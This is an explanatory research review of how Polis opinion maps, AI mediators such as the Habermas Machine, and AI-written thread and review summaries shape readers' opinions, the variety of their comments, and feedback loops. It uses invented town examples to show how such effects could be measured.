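
Finally, the software sorts people into groups using k-means. This places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates people most clearly.

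In 2015, organisers in Taiwan used Polis for a conversation about regulating Uber, and nearly 2,000 people took part. After moderation and the removal of people who had cast fewer than seven votes, 1,238 participants and 98 comments remained. The software found one group in favour of Uber and one against. The two axes of its map captured 22% and 6.2% of the variation in votes, so the map left out almost 72%. Some of the missing variation was probably noise, but a reader can't tell from the map how much.

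The middle of a map is also hard to interpret. A dot there may represent someone with mixed views or someone who cast few votes, because Polis fills in missing votes with averages, which pull people towards the centre. Polis tries to correct for this by moving people who cast few votes outwards. For example, it doubles the distance from the centre for someone who voted on a quarter of the statements. Small and colleagues call the correction somewhat ad hoc.

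### A score for agreement across groups

To find common ground, Polis calculates how strongly each group supports a statement and multiplies the results:

consensus score = product over all groups of (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 stop a few votes from producing an extreme result. A group that has not voted on a statement gets a value of one half.

Suppose there is a group of 100 people and a group of 50, and everyone votes on two statements.

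| Agree in the group of 100 | Agree in the group of 50 | Support overall | Calculation | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 73% | 81/102 × 31/52 | 0.47 |
| 95 | 10 | 70% | 96/102 × 11/52 | 0.20 |

An agreement percentage would make the two statements look almost equally popular. The consensus score is lower for the second statement because most of the smaller group rejects it. Small and colleagues describe this as protection against the tyranny of the majority.

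The protection works only for minorities that the software has recognised as groups. If it had put all 150 people in one group, the scores would be 0.73 and 0.70, and the smaller group's objection would almost disappear. The number of groups also affects the score directly. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two large groups but only 0.33 with five, so scores from different conversations aren't comparable, and a score of 0.47 doesn't mean that 47% of people agree.

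In the Uber conversation, both groups broadly supported liability insurance for drivers and better taxi services. Their agreement depended partly on wording. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that the taxi service could improve. Both groups also called safety a top priority but disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer. A reader who sees only the consensus statements could therefore overestimate how much of the dispute is settled.

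People who vote in Polis may get a similar impression, because the software is designed to show popular statements more often. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) calculates that after ten votes, a statement that everyone supports has 121 times the priority of one that everyone rejects, if both divide the groups to the same degree. A bug removed this preference from March 2025 to July 2026.

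### Two camps from an even spread

Polis's method can divide people into two groups even when there is no gap between them. Suppose a thousand residents hold views spread evenly from 0 (complete opposition to the closure) to 100 (complete support). Polis chooses the number of groups using the silhouette coefficient, which compares each person's average distance to members of their own group, *a*, with their average distance to members of the nearest other group, *b*. When *a* is smaller than *b*, the person's score is 1 − *a*/*b*. A score near 1 means the person clearly belongs to their group, and a score near 0 means they are on its border.

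For these residents, the average score is about 0.63 with two groups, 0.59 with three, 0.57 with four and 0.56 with five, so the software would choose two. Residents at 49 and 51 would then be in opposite groups, although they agree about almost everything, and the resident at 51 would be in the same group as someone at 100. With three groups, the same town would appear to have a large moderate middle.

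Polis cannot place all participants in a single group, because the silhouette coefficient it uses needs a second group for comparison. Its results can therefore never show that participants do not form separate camps.

Polis usually sorts participants into two groups. Gelauff collected 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each, and Polis had reported two groups in 85 (75%) of the 114 with a recorded number of groups. Gelauff then regrouped the final votes from scratch in the 112 conversations where this was possible. The number of groups changed in 42 of them, rising in 33. The results differ because Polis starts each update from the previous one, so the groups it reports can depend on the order in which votes arrived.

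Gelauff does not consider either set of results more correct. Some of the two-group maps surely reflect real divisions, as the Uber map probably did, but reports on these conversations often lead with the number of groups as though it were a finding about the public. A reader who sees "two opinion groups" on a map should know that the software had to find at least two.

### Common ground or sides to join?

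The developers of Polis hoped that showing participants their groups and their common ground would help resolve deadlocked issues. In 2021 they acknowledged that no study had measured exactly how showing the map of these groups affects what participants do. Some organisers hide the map during voting in case it influences people.

People are bad at estimating one another's opinions, which is one reason to show readers a map of opinion groups. *Visualizing "We the People"* (Schirch and Goldberg, 2026) cites a survey in which US partisans thought that 55% of their opponents held extreme views, when the true figure was about 30%. An accurate map could correct this, and readers who clicked on a group could also find statements they would have missed by skimming the top comments.

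Some older evidence suggests that a map's design affects how divided people seem. In a 2009 experiment by Rutchick and colleagues, which Schirch and Goldberg describe, people saw US election results either as red and blue states or in shades of purple that showed each party's share. Those who saw red and blue thought the country was more divided and stereotyped the states' residents more. Consider.it, a discussion tool from 2012, avoided fixed groups by asking people to list arguments for and against a proposal and place themselves on a slider. A slider shows when someone has mixed feelings, whereas a map with two outlined groups makes that person look like a member of one of them.

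The argument against sorting opinions is that labelled groups encourage people to take sides. *Polarizing Political Polls* (Holder and Bearfield, 2023) tested this with 1,212 people in the United States and five fairly obscure policies, such as importing prescription drugs from Canada. Some participants saw a chart with invented levels of support among Democrats and Republicans, some read a sentence about which party favoured the policy, and others saw a neutral image. When the chart showed their own party opposing a policy, participants rated their support 4.9 points lower on a 100-point scale than those who saw the neutral image. The sentence lowered support by 4.7 points, so a narrative summary that names the groups could have a similar effect to a chart.

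Party loyalties are much older and stronger than any loyalty to "Group A" on a map the reader has just seen, so a Polis map may have a smaller effect. It may still have some effect, since Holder and Bearfield cite research in which people were more influenced by others who merely shared their birthday. Charts of opinion among all US adults also moved people towards the displayed view, so part of the effect may come from people's general tendency to follow a majority. Holder and Bearfield also tried charts that emphasised common ground, which neither brought the parties closer together nor pushed them further apart.

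None of these results shows whether people learned new reasons. A map of Polis statements may not teach reasons well, because each statement has at most 140 characters and nobody can reply to it. Participants also see only part of the conversation. In Gelauff's data, the typical first session lasted about four minutes, and in conversations that kept admitting new statements, the median participant voted on 15% of the available statements.

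A more direct way to broaden a discussion is to add the arguments it lacks. In two preregistered experiments, *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a chatbot that followed chatroom conversations, identified missing arguments and introduced them. The range of arguments grew, whether or not participants knew that the bot was an AI. This approach doesn't sort people into groups, so it doesn't give them a side to join. However, the experiments measured the arguments participants expressed in the chatroom, and someone reading a finished thread might learn less.

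### One statement for the whole group

Some systems look for a statement that everyone can accept instead of mapping different opinions. The best-known is the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) argues that voting on separate statements, as in Polis, may miss the reasoning that people need to find agreement.

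In the experiments, groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in an election to select the leading drafts, which the members then ranked themselves. They wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system produced revised versions for another vote. In a separate comparison, participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a trained but non-professional human mediator 56% of the time.

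The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of a group that agreed with a position and the percentage that disagreed. This gap widened by about eight percentage points on average. When a five-person group goes from a three-to-two split to four-to-one, the gap widens by 40 points, so the average change was equivalent to about one person switching sides in every five groups. In the first of the three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

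The researchers recruited another 372 people to test whether learning what others thought was enough to make people converge. These participants read and rated one another's opinions without receiving a group statement, and agreement in their groups did not change. This is good evidence that seeing other opinions was not enough to produce the convergence.

The comparison does not show how much the statement itself contributed. The researchers recruited the comparison groups separately, so their members may have differed in other ways. Groups with a statement could also criticise a draft and see the system respond, which may itself make people more willing to compromise. The AI may not have been essential either, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where participants preferred the human mediator's statement.

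The experiments also did not give different groups equally accurate statements with different slants, so they cannot separate changes caused by the summaries from changes with other causes. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority, and found no clear relationship. That is mildly reassuring, but the software could only roughly estimate which way a text leaned, so a weak relationship would be hard to detect.

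Convergence also differs from broader perspectives, because a group can agree more while each member knows no more reasons than before. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants and only seeks common ground among people who are already informed. People may also endorse a statement without changing their minds. In 60% of rounds, participants said their view had not changed, yet in 67% they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of what they now thought. Some may have preferred the AI's writing.

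*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's more basic objection to optimising for agreement, which is that consensus is not the proper goal of deliberation, even in Habermas's own theory. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. The difference between a statement of consensus and a record of disagreement matters a great deal to an outside reader. "We agree that young people deserve a voice" hides the dispute about the voting age, while "some of us think 16-year-olds are ready to vote, and others want better civic education first" explains it.

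### Later experiments and extreme opinions

*Beyond Moderation* tested an approach called Dynamic Deliberation, in which an AI writes consensus statements between rounds of discussion, participants vote on them, and the AI suggests topics for the next round. Participants had more nuanced conversations and preferred the conversations and their outcomes, with the strongest effects among people who started with the most extreme views. A nuanced conversation may broaden participants' perspectives, but liking the outcome is not evidence that it did. Because the approach combines consensus statements with suggested topics, it is also impossible to tell from the overall result which of them helped.

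Studies of people with extreme views need a comparison group, because someone who gives an extreme answer once will often give a milder one the next time. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) measured this tendency with and without deliberation. In one analysis, it was 0.526 among people who had not deliberated and 0.564 among those who had, where a higher number means that extreme answers moved more towards the average. Deliberation made a difference, but only comparing participants' answers before and after it would have greatly overestimated its effect.

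People can also become more moderate without reading a group statement. *Beyond argumentation* reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants in which an AI asked people to explain the arguments for their own positions. This moderated extreme views on one kind of gun regulation, compared with tasks such as having an AI correct participants' grammar.

Preparing alone before a discussion also seems to help groups converge. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured the distance between the two most extreme opinions in each group before and after a discussion. That distance shrank by 0.56 points in groups whose members had first reflected with an AI, by 0.45 in groups that used a static version of the exercise, and by 0.37 in the remaining groups. Even the groups that converged least converged about two-thirds as much as the AI groups. A platform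 that added consensus statements to a discussion could therefore easily credit them with changes that came from people thinking and talking.

### Can readers explain the other side?

Two tests would measure more directly whether a reader's view has broadened. In the first, readers list as many distinct reasons as they can for each side. Two people who don't know which display each reader saw then count the reasons, treating paraphrases such as "shops will lose trade" and "businesses will suffer" as one.

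The count for each side matters more than the total. Suppose a supporter of the closure lists three reasons for it and one against before seeing a map, and five for and one against afterwards. Her total has risen from four to six, but she knows no more about her opponents' reasons. A second reader who starts with the same counts and ends with three reasons on each side also reaches a total of six, but has gained a broader view.

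The second test is whether opponents would accept the reader's statement of their view. Researchers call a version of this an Ideological Turing Test. A supporter of the closure writes the case against it as an opponent would, and real opponents judge it without knowing who wrote it. The judges should also rate statements by genuine opponents, because people on the same side often disagree about their best arguments. In an invented example, the judges accept 80% of the genuine statements, 40% of those by people who skimmed the thread and 60% of those by people who saw a map. The map has then closed half the gap between the skimmers and the genuine opponents.

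Both tests have weaknesses. A reader could copy phrases from the display without understanding them, so it would help to test people a day later or ask how an opponent would answer a new objection. Writing from the other side's perspective might also change the writer. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) studied this possibility by comparing people who argued for their own side with people who argued for the opposite one, and tracking their positions and feelings towards opponents. Researchers who also want to know whether a map changed readers' opinions should therefore record those opinions before giving this test.

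Many projects ask people whether they feel they saw more sides, which is much easier than testing whether they did. In September 2025, Jigsaw, a Google unit, and the Napolitan Institute ran an online conversation about freedom and equality with over 2,400 Americans. An AI turned their answers into an interactive map of opinions. Schirch and Jigsaw's Goldberg report that 75% of participants felt they understood different viewpoints better.

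That is weak evidence of broadening. Participants had also answered follow-up questions about their own beliefs and read other people's comments, so the map may not have caused the feeling. People who enjoyed taking part may also have answered generously, and 97% wanted to take part again. Seeing five coloured groups could also make readers feel they understand five perspectives, even if they couldn't state a reason from any of them.

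In *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, Venkat (2024) randomly assigned a nationally representative sample to different summaries of a discussion. Participants felt that a method based on voting theory represented their concerns better than Polis's grouping did. This finding is useful for a platform that wants participants to feel heard, but it doesn't show whether either method broadened their view, because a summary can represent a reader's concerns perfectly without teaching them anything about other people's.

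Self-reports can still be useful alongside a test. In the chatbot experiments, both objective and subjective measures showed a wider range of arguments, which is more convincing than either result alone.

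## Do summaries make readers' views and comments more alike?

Readers of the same summary can each learn new reasons and still become more alike, because they all learn the same ones. Homogenisation can mean that people's opinions move closer together, that their comments become more like one another, or that their comments become more like the summary. Any of these can happen without the others. Most of the evidence is about comments, with some results showing more similarity and others less.

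### Spread and similarity

Researchers often measure the variety of opinions with the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between an opinion and the average. In an invented example, five residents rate their support for closing Market Street on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What they read | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments only | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 28 |
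| Comments and one summary | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50 | 14 |
| Comments and a different summary | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 28 |

The summary in the middle row halved the spread of opinions, but comparing only average opinions would show no effect. The summary in the bottom row moved everyone 10 points towards the closure and left them just as far apart. Govers and colleagues found a pull towards a reported majority, which could produce either pattern, depending on whether only the minority moves or everyone does.

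The standard deviation doesn't show whether ratings are evenly spread or split into two camps. Ratings of 18, 18, 50, 82 and 82 have almost the same standard deviation as those in the top row, so a study should also show the individual ratings.

For comments, software first turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares two lists by multiplying the numbers in the same positions, adding up the results and dividing by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

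A toy version with one number per topic shows how comments can move towards a summary and away from one another. Suppose a summary of the Market Street thread covers cafés, child safety, access and lost trade, but not the mayor, so its list is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). Without the summary, the next four people all write about the mayor, so each comment is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). These comments have a similarity of 1 with one another and 0 with the summary. With the summary, each person picks a different point from it, so their comments have a similarity of 0 with one another and 0.5 with the summary.

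### Better comments, but fewer of them

In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, people who saw summaries engaged less and wrote comments closer in meaning to the summaries. Their comments were also better, with no systematic increase in toxicity or negative emotion. The researchers suggest that the summaries work as "informational anchors" that channel how people express political arguments.

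As the toy example shows, comments can match the summaries more closely without becoming more like one another. Anchoring is also only one possible reason for the closer match. A summary may simply keep people on the subject, and comments that stay on the subject will be closer to any decent summary of it. The rise in quality could have the same effect, because a comment that gives a reason will usually be closer to a summary of people's reasons than "lol, typical council" is. The better comments and the closer match may therefore partly reflect the same change.

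The drop in engagement allows another explanation. If the people who would have posted jokes read the summary and left, the remaining comments would be closer to the summary on average, even if no one else changed what they wrote.

People's replies also tend to resemble earlier posts when there is no AI on the page. Santagiustina and Cruciani (2026), in *The geometry of online conversations and the causal antecedents of conflictual discourse*, studied 2,375 messages about climate change from 4forums.com, a now-closed political debate site. They used a language model to rate whether each reply agreed or disagreed with the post it answered, how respectful it was, and how emotional it was. Replies tended to match the post they answered on all three measures, and to a lesser extent the earlier replies to the same post. This may be partly because people choose to answer posts that suit their mood,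 but it suggests that any text at the top of a thread could influence what follows. An experiment would need to compare AI summaries with other text, such as a reader's pinned comment, to show that the summaries have a distinct effect.

### Comparing comments with a summary nobody saw

A better test of anchoring uses two accurate summaries of the same thread. One group sees a summary that leads with the cafés, another sees one that leads with the pharmacy, and a third sees neither. The researchers compare every comment with both summaries, whether or not the commenter saw them. The numbers below are made up.

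| Comments written after seeing | Similarity to the café summary | Similarity to the pharmacy summary |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| The café summary | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| The pharmacy summary | 0.50 | 0.51 |

People who saw the café summary wrote comments that were 0.15 closer to it than comments by people who saw no summary. But their comments were also 0.10 closer to the pharmacy summary, which they had not seen, so only the remaining 0.05 came from the specific summary they saw. The same is true of people who saw the pharmacy summary. Researchers who tested just one summary would have reported the whole 0.15 and might have called it anchoring.

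Each summary needs to be shown to some readers, because one may be more typical of the thread than the other. In this example, the café summary is more typical, so every group's comments are somewhat closer to it than they would be if the two were equally typical. For people who saw the café summary, the difference between the two scores is 0.09, which overstates that summary's effect. For people who saw the pharmacy summary, the corresponding difference is only 0.01. Averaging the two differences gives the correct figure of 0.05.

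The shared 0.10 may not be harmless. If both summaries mention the pharmacy, someone who would never have thought of it may write about it after reading either one. This test would count that as part of the shared rise, along with people staying on the subject. It measures the influence of one summary's emphasis and wording, not the full effect of adding a summary.

Even a clear result would not show whether the comments had become less varied. The researchers should also compare the comments within each group with one another, using the same number of comments from each group. Otherwise, a group with fewer comments might seem to have fewer ideas just because fewer people wrote.

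### AI text can also make a discussion more varied

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) tested AI agents that posted their own comments in discussions. Human posts were less alike when AI took part. The average similarity between the first 15 human posts in each thread was 0.40 without AI, 0.30 with generic AI agents and 0.31 with agents that had personas. In the researchers' simulations, however, discussions written entirely by AI had been much less varied than human ones.

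This is weak evidence, because the 221 participants were spread over only nine threads. For example, if three threads had no AI, two could have scored 0.30 and the third 0.60, perhaps because everyone in it repeated the same complaint, and that thread alone would produce the whole gap. If the effect is real, it seems mostly indirect, since participants wrote about two comments each on average, and only about 0.3 of those were replies to the AI.

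The chatbot in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, which introduced missing arguments, had a similar effect. In the second of two experiments, groups with the bot made about 8% more distinct arguments than groups without it when the bot was labelled an AI moderator, and about 13% more when it was labelled just a moderator.

A summary usually repeats what people have already said, while these agents and the chatbot could add something new. That could explain why the agents and chatbot broadened discussions. But a summary could also broaden a discussion somewhat by including a good point from, say, the three-hundredth comment, which few readers had reached.

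### What happened to hotel reviews

Review sites provide evidence from real users over several months. Their summaries appear in a similar place on the page to summaries of discussion threads, although reviewers mostly describe their own experience instead of answering one another.

TripAdvisor began showing AI summaries above the reviews of some hotels in November 2023. In *The Effect of Review Summary*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared TripAdvisor reviews of 619 of these hotels with reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, which had no such summaries. A real change at a hotel, such as a broken lift, should affect its reviews on both sites, whereas a summary on TripAdvisor should mainly affect reviews there.

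After the summaries appeared, the number of new TripAdvisor reviews fell by about 18% relative to Expedia, and their average rating rose by 0.056 stars. The reviews also became more similar to the summaries in topic, tone, length and reading difficulty. The rise in topic similarity was only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a sample of more than 89,000 reviews can reveal changes too small for any reader to notice.

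Cheng and colleagues think that reviewers learned from the summaries and imitated them, but a change in who wrote reviews could explain much of the result. The share of strongly negative reviews fell by 1.2 percentage points. If a strongly negative review gives one star and other reviews average four, this change alone would raise the average rating by 0.036 stars, about two-thirds of the observed increase. Because the summaries were very positive, having fewer strongly negative reviews would also make reviews more like the summaries on average.

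Angry guests may have stopped writing for different reasons. Cheng and colleagues suggest that summaries replace reviews, so people see less need to contribute. Guests with a complaint about mould, for example, may instead feel out of place posting it beneath a summary full of praise. In that case, the loss of variety would matter more, because the missing reviews would contain information that the summary lacked.

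Topic similarity rose by almost the same amount among inexperienced users (0.006) and experienced users (0.005), so the estimates don't really support the researchers' further conclusion that it was mainly inexperienced users who imitated the summaries. Only the increase among inexperienced users was statistically significant, but the study had far fewer reviews by experienced users.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions* that reviewers on two large Chinese travel sites tried to be different. After a site introduced summaries of the review text, a larger share of reviews included photos, and the text-only reviews became more novel in meaning. When summaries covered both text and photos, the share of reviews with photos fell, but the photos in those reviews became more novel. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to people's need for uniqueness,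 since a summary shows them what others have already said.

This explanation is plausible, but the mix of reviewers may have changed here too. If people with routine things to say began adding photos, their reviews would no longer count as text-only. The remaining text-only reviews would then be more novel on average, even if their writers had not changed how they write.

### Richer reviews can be less varied

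The Weibo study, *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, describes two more studies of online shopping that seem to conflict. Alavi and Nozari (2025) found that AI summaries reduced the diversity of topics in later reviews, which they attributed to anchoring. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that summaries made reviews richer in content, and suggest that reviewers put in more effort because the summary showed them that their reviews had influence.

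These findings can both be true, even of the same reviews. Suppose four people review a restaurant, and one writes about the food, one about the service, one about the noise and one about the price. A summary then lists all four topics, and the next four reviewers each cover all of them. Each new review is richer, covering four topics instead of one, but they all cover the same four. This helps people who read only one review, but anyone who reads all four learns about no more topics than before.

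Writing tools could have the same double effect. *AI in the Pen* (2025) found that the AI writing guidance Yelp introduced in April 2023 encouraged reviewers to cover more aspects of a meal. This makes each review more complete, but it may also make reviews more alike if everyone gets the same prompts.

The studies also differ in ways that could produce results that really do disagree. Photos gave reviewers on the Chinese sites another way to stand out. On TripAdvisor, readers could click from each topic in the summary to the reviews behind it, which may have made the summary seem more complete and left them with less to add. People probably also try harder to avoid repetition in a hotel review than in a political comment, because a second complaint about hard beds adds little, but a second person who opposes a road closure still wants to be counted.

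### When comments feed the next summary

A site may write a new summary as comments arrive. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026), a set of slides about consumer reviews, includes a diagram of how AI summaries change the review process. Previously, one customer read another's review and then wrote their own. Now the customer reads an AI summary of earlier reviews, and the review they write becomes material for a later summary.

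This loop can make an omitted concern rarer in the comments themselves. Suppose ten of the first forty comments on Market Street raise access for people with limited mobility, but the summary leaves this out. Half of the next forty commenters rely on the summary and don't mention access. The other half mention it at the original rate of one in four, which adds five comments. Access now comes up in 15 of 80 comments, or 19% instead of 25%, and another forty commenters like these would reduce it to 17%. Leaving access out of the next summary is then easier to justify. Someone who checked that summary against the thread would not realise that an earlier summary had helped make the concern rare.

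The summary could also influence people who never read it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) cites research in which AI's influence carried over into later interactions between people, affecting their language and what they paid attention to. Commenters who skipped the summary may also mention access less often if they reply to those who read it.

It is uncertain whether real loops do this. On Weibo, the tone of the summaries had no significant effect on the tone of later posts. The most detailed analysis of such a loop is *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), which combines measurements of AI text with a model of how opinions spread. It covers AI that edits or explains individual posts rather than AI that summarizes threads.

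Researchers found that AI can shift the opinion a post expresses. They gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and asked them to write or improve social media posts while preserving the original voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In the main analysis, the researchers kept only edited posts that stayed on the same side as the original, since a user would be unlikely to publish the opposite of their own view. Gemma 3, one of Google's small open models, shifted posts towards "in favour" on topics such as feminism and abortion, and towards "against" on atheism. The other models shifted posts in broadly similar ways.

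The researchers did not measure whether reading these posts changed anyone's mind. For that step, they used a mathematical model in which people repeatedly update their opinions:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion of others, as it appears after AI editing

Here λ is a person's stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI turns an opinion *x* into *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, where *ν* is the position the AI treats as neutral. The closer *m* is to 1, the less the AI changes the opinion.

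Suppose the average opinion is 0.5, *ν* is 0.8, *m* is 0.9 and everyone's λ is 0.2. A single round of editing makes the average post look like 0.53, a bias of 0.03. People see these posts, shift their opinions slightly and write new posts, which the AI edits again. The average opinion rises from 0.5 to 0.524, 0.541 and 0.554, then settles at about 0.586, a total shift almost three times the original bias.

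If everyone is equally stubborn and connected people influence each other equally, this multiplier is (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)). Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the multiplier to about 0.9, which means that people that stubborn end up moving by less than the bias in a single edit. Whether the loop amplifies a slant depends heavily on λ, which nobody has measured for readers of comment threads.

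Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. They invented the users' opinions and estimated the shifts from the edited posts. When 60% of users had AI edit their posts, the average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This was the largest ratio in any setting they tried, and a large multiple of a very small bias can still be a small shift. The simulation also assumed that these users had AI edit every post in every round.

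The effects on public opinion reported by Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) come from simulations, as the Oxford Internet Institute's article about the study explains. But someone who saw only the article's headline, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, could easily think that the researchers had observed the effects.

Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI in their model to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and never changes its mind. A summarizer with a consistent slant would be in much the same position, so the model may fit summaries quite well in this respect. However, unlike readers of an edited post, who do not see the original, readers of a summary can usually scroll down to the original comments.

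Their audit of X, formerly Twitter, shows that one sentence in a platform's prompt can create such a slant across many posts. On X, an AI called Grok can explain posts to readers. The researchers recreated this feature for 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, and had another AI model classify the resulting 1,170 claims. For posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For posts opposing abortion rights, most of the claims supported the post's position and only 4% opposed it. The imbalance was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed a sentence encouraging Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. This part of the study measured what Grok wrote, not its effect on readers.

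### Shared corrections and shared mistakes

Convergence is good when people come to agree on something true. Suppose five residents estimate how many extra cars a day would use Mill Lane if Market Street closed. The correct answer is 300, which one commenter has quoted from a traffic study. The table compares what might happen with no summary, with a summary that gives the correct figure, and with one that gives it as 400.

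| Summary | Residents' estimates | Average error per person | Error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 | 120 | 0 |
| Says 300 | 280, 290, 300, 310, 320 | 12 | 0 |
| Says 400 | 380, 390, 400, 410, 420 | 100 | 100 |

Both summaries reduced the spread of estimates by 90%, so a measure of homogenisation would not distinguish the correct summary from the wrong one. The wrong summary made individual estimates slightly more accurate on average, because it moved the most extreme guesses closer to the truth. But without a summary, the residents' errors had cancelled out, and the group's average was exactly right. After everyone read the same wrong figure, the errors all went in the same direction, so a council that averaged the residents' estimates would get a less accurate figure.

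Agreement also makes the mistake harder to notice. When residents' guesses range from 100 to 500, the disagreement gives them an obvious reason to look for the traffic study, which they lack when everyone says about 400. This is the same problem as with copied comments, except that here everyone has copied from the summary.

People may cause some shared errors deliberately. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* argues that fake reviews tend to contain more of the common themes that summaries extract than genuine reviews do, so sellers who use fake reviews would get more positive summaries. A campaign group could try the same in a thread by having its members repeat a few standard phrases. Someone reading the comments might notice the repetition, but a summary would probably present it as what "many commenters say".

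Using several summarizers would help if they made different mistakes, since some of the errors would cancel out. It would help less with political slant, because the models Tsirtsis and colleagues tested tended to shift posts in similar directions even though they came from five families.

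## When does a change of opinion reflect understanding, and when the summary?

Suppose a woman who supports closing Market Street reads a summary, learns that some people could no longer reach the pharmacy, and becomes less keen. She has changed her mind for a good reason. Her neighbour reads a summary that doesn't mention the pharmacy, and he supports the closure as much as before. A study that counted only changes of opinion would record an effect on her and none on him, even though his summary left out a relevant fact.

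A change of opinion doesn't by itself show that a summary helped or manipulated the reader, and a reader whose opinion stays the same may have missed something worth learning. To interpret either result, researchers need to know what the same reader would have thought after reading something else.

Readers can't simply report how much a summary changed their opinion. Graham and Coppock (2021) found that when people are asked how much some information changed their attitude, they often describe the attitude itself. Someone who already strongly favoured the closure might answer that a summary made her much more favourable, even if it had no effect. Graham and Coppock got far less biased answers by asking people what they would have thought without the information. But that question compares a summary with no summary, and a reader has little idea what she would have thought after reading a different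 one.

People also tend to underestimate a summary's influence. In about 28% of cases in the product experiment by Wang and colleagues, the AI summary moved a participant's rating more than the customer reviews did, but the participant ranked the reviews as more helpful. The opposite happened in only about 5% of cases.

### Four averages for one town

Let *Y* be a resident's support for the closure on a scale from 0 to 100. Each resident has four possible values of *Y*, one each after reading nothing, the full thread, summary A and summary B. Reading one version can affect how a resident responds to the next, so researchers have to assign residents to the four conditions at random and compare the average *Y* in each. The figures below are invented.

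| What residents read | Average *Y* | Compared with nothing | Compared with the full thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | – | −6 |
| The full thread | 56 | +6 | – |
| Summary A | 62 | +12 | +6 |
| Summary B | 54 | +4 | −2 |

Summary A made readers 12 points more favourable and summary B 4 points, a difference of 8 points. The full thread would have made them 6 points more favourable, so A's effect was 6 points larger than the thread's and B's was 2 points smaller.

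If A and B are equally accurate, those 8 points are the summary-driven change, because they depend entirely on which summary people happened to see. They measure a difference between the two summaries, so they can't be attributed to A alone. Nor can A's 12 points be divided into 8 caused by the summary and 4 caused by understanding. The 4 points that both summaries produced might come from good arguments in the thread or from a fault that A and B share. The 8 points might include real learning if A explained an argument that B only mentioned.

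Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If readers of both summaries had averaged 58, the choice of summary might have made no difference to anyone. Or summary A might have left cyclists 10 points more favourable than B would have, and an equal number of drivers 10 points less favourable.

### The full thread as a benchmark

When people read a summary instead of the comments, the obvious benchmark is the full thread. If people who read everything end up at 56, a summary that leaves its readers at 62 is a poor substitute in at least one respect. The shopping experiment reported by UC San Diego compared readers of reviews with readers of summaries in this way, without anyone having to decide whether the products were worth buying.

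However, the order of comments in the thread can also shift readers' opinions. Suppose thread readers average 59 when the site puts the most popular comments first and 53 when it puts the newest first. Readers of summary B would then average 5 points below thread readers in the first case and 1 point above them in the second, even though the summary is the same.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence that order matters. Their summaries moved ratings much more when people saw them before the customer reviews than afterwards, while the reviews had about the same effect in either position. The experiment did not vary the order of the reviews, so it provides little evidence about how much the sorting of a thread matters. Researchers could shuffle the comments for each reader and average the results, but the benchmark would then be a thread that no visitor to the site sees.

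Rudeness in a thread can also change readers' opinions. A resident might turn against the closure because one of its supporters called drivers dinosaurs. A summary that kept the supporter's argument but dropped the insult would leave her more favourable to the closure than the thread did, which seems like an improvement. Much the same applies to people who post a lot. If one opponent wrote nine of the forty comments, readers of the thread see his point nine times, and they may think it is widely shared or find it harder to forget.

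The 6-point gap between summary A and the thread shows that replacing one with the other changes readers' opinions. Researchers would have to find out what in the thread, or missing from the summary, produced the gap before calling it a distortion.

### Two accurate summaries

The researchers can compare two accurate summaries without knowing whether the closure is a good idea or how an ideal reader would weigh the cafés against the pharmacy. If readers of the two summaries still end up 8 points apart, whoever chooses the summary has some influence over opinion in the town.

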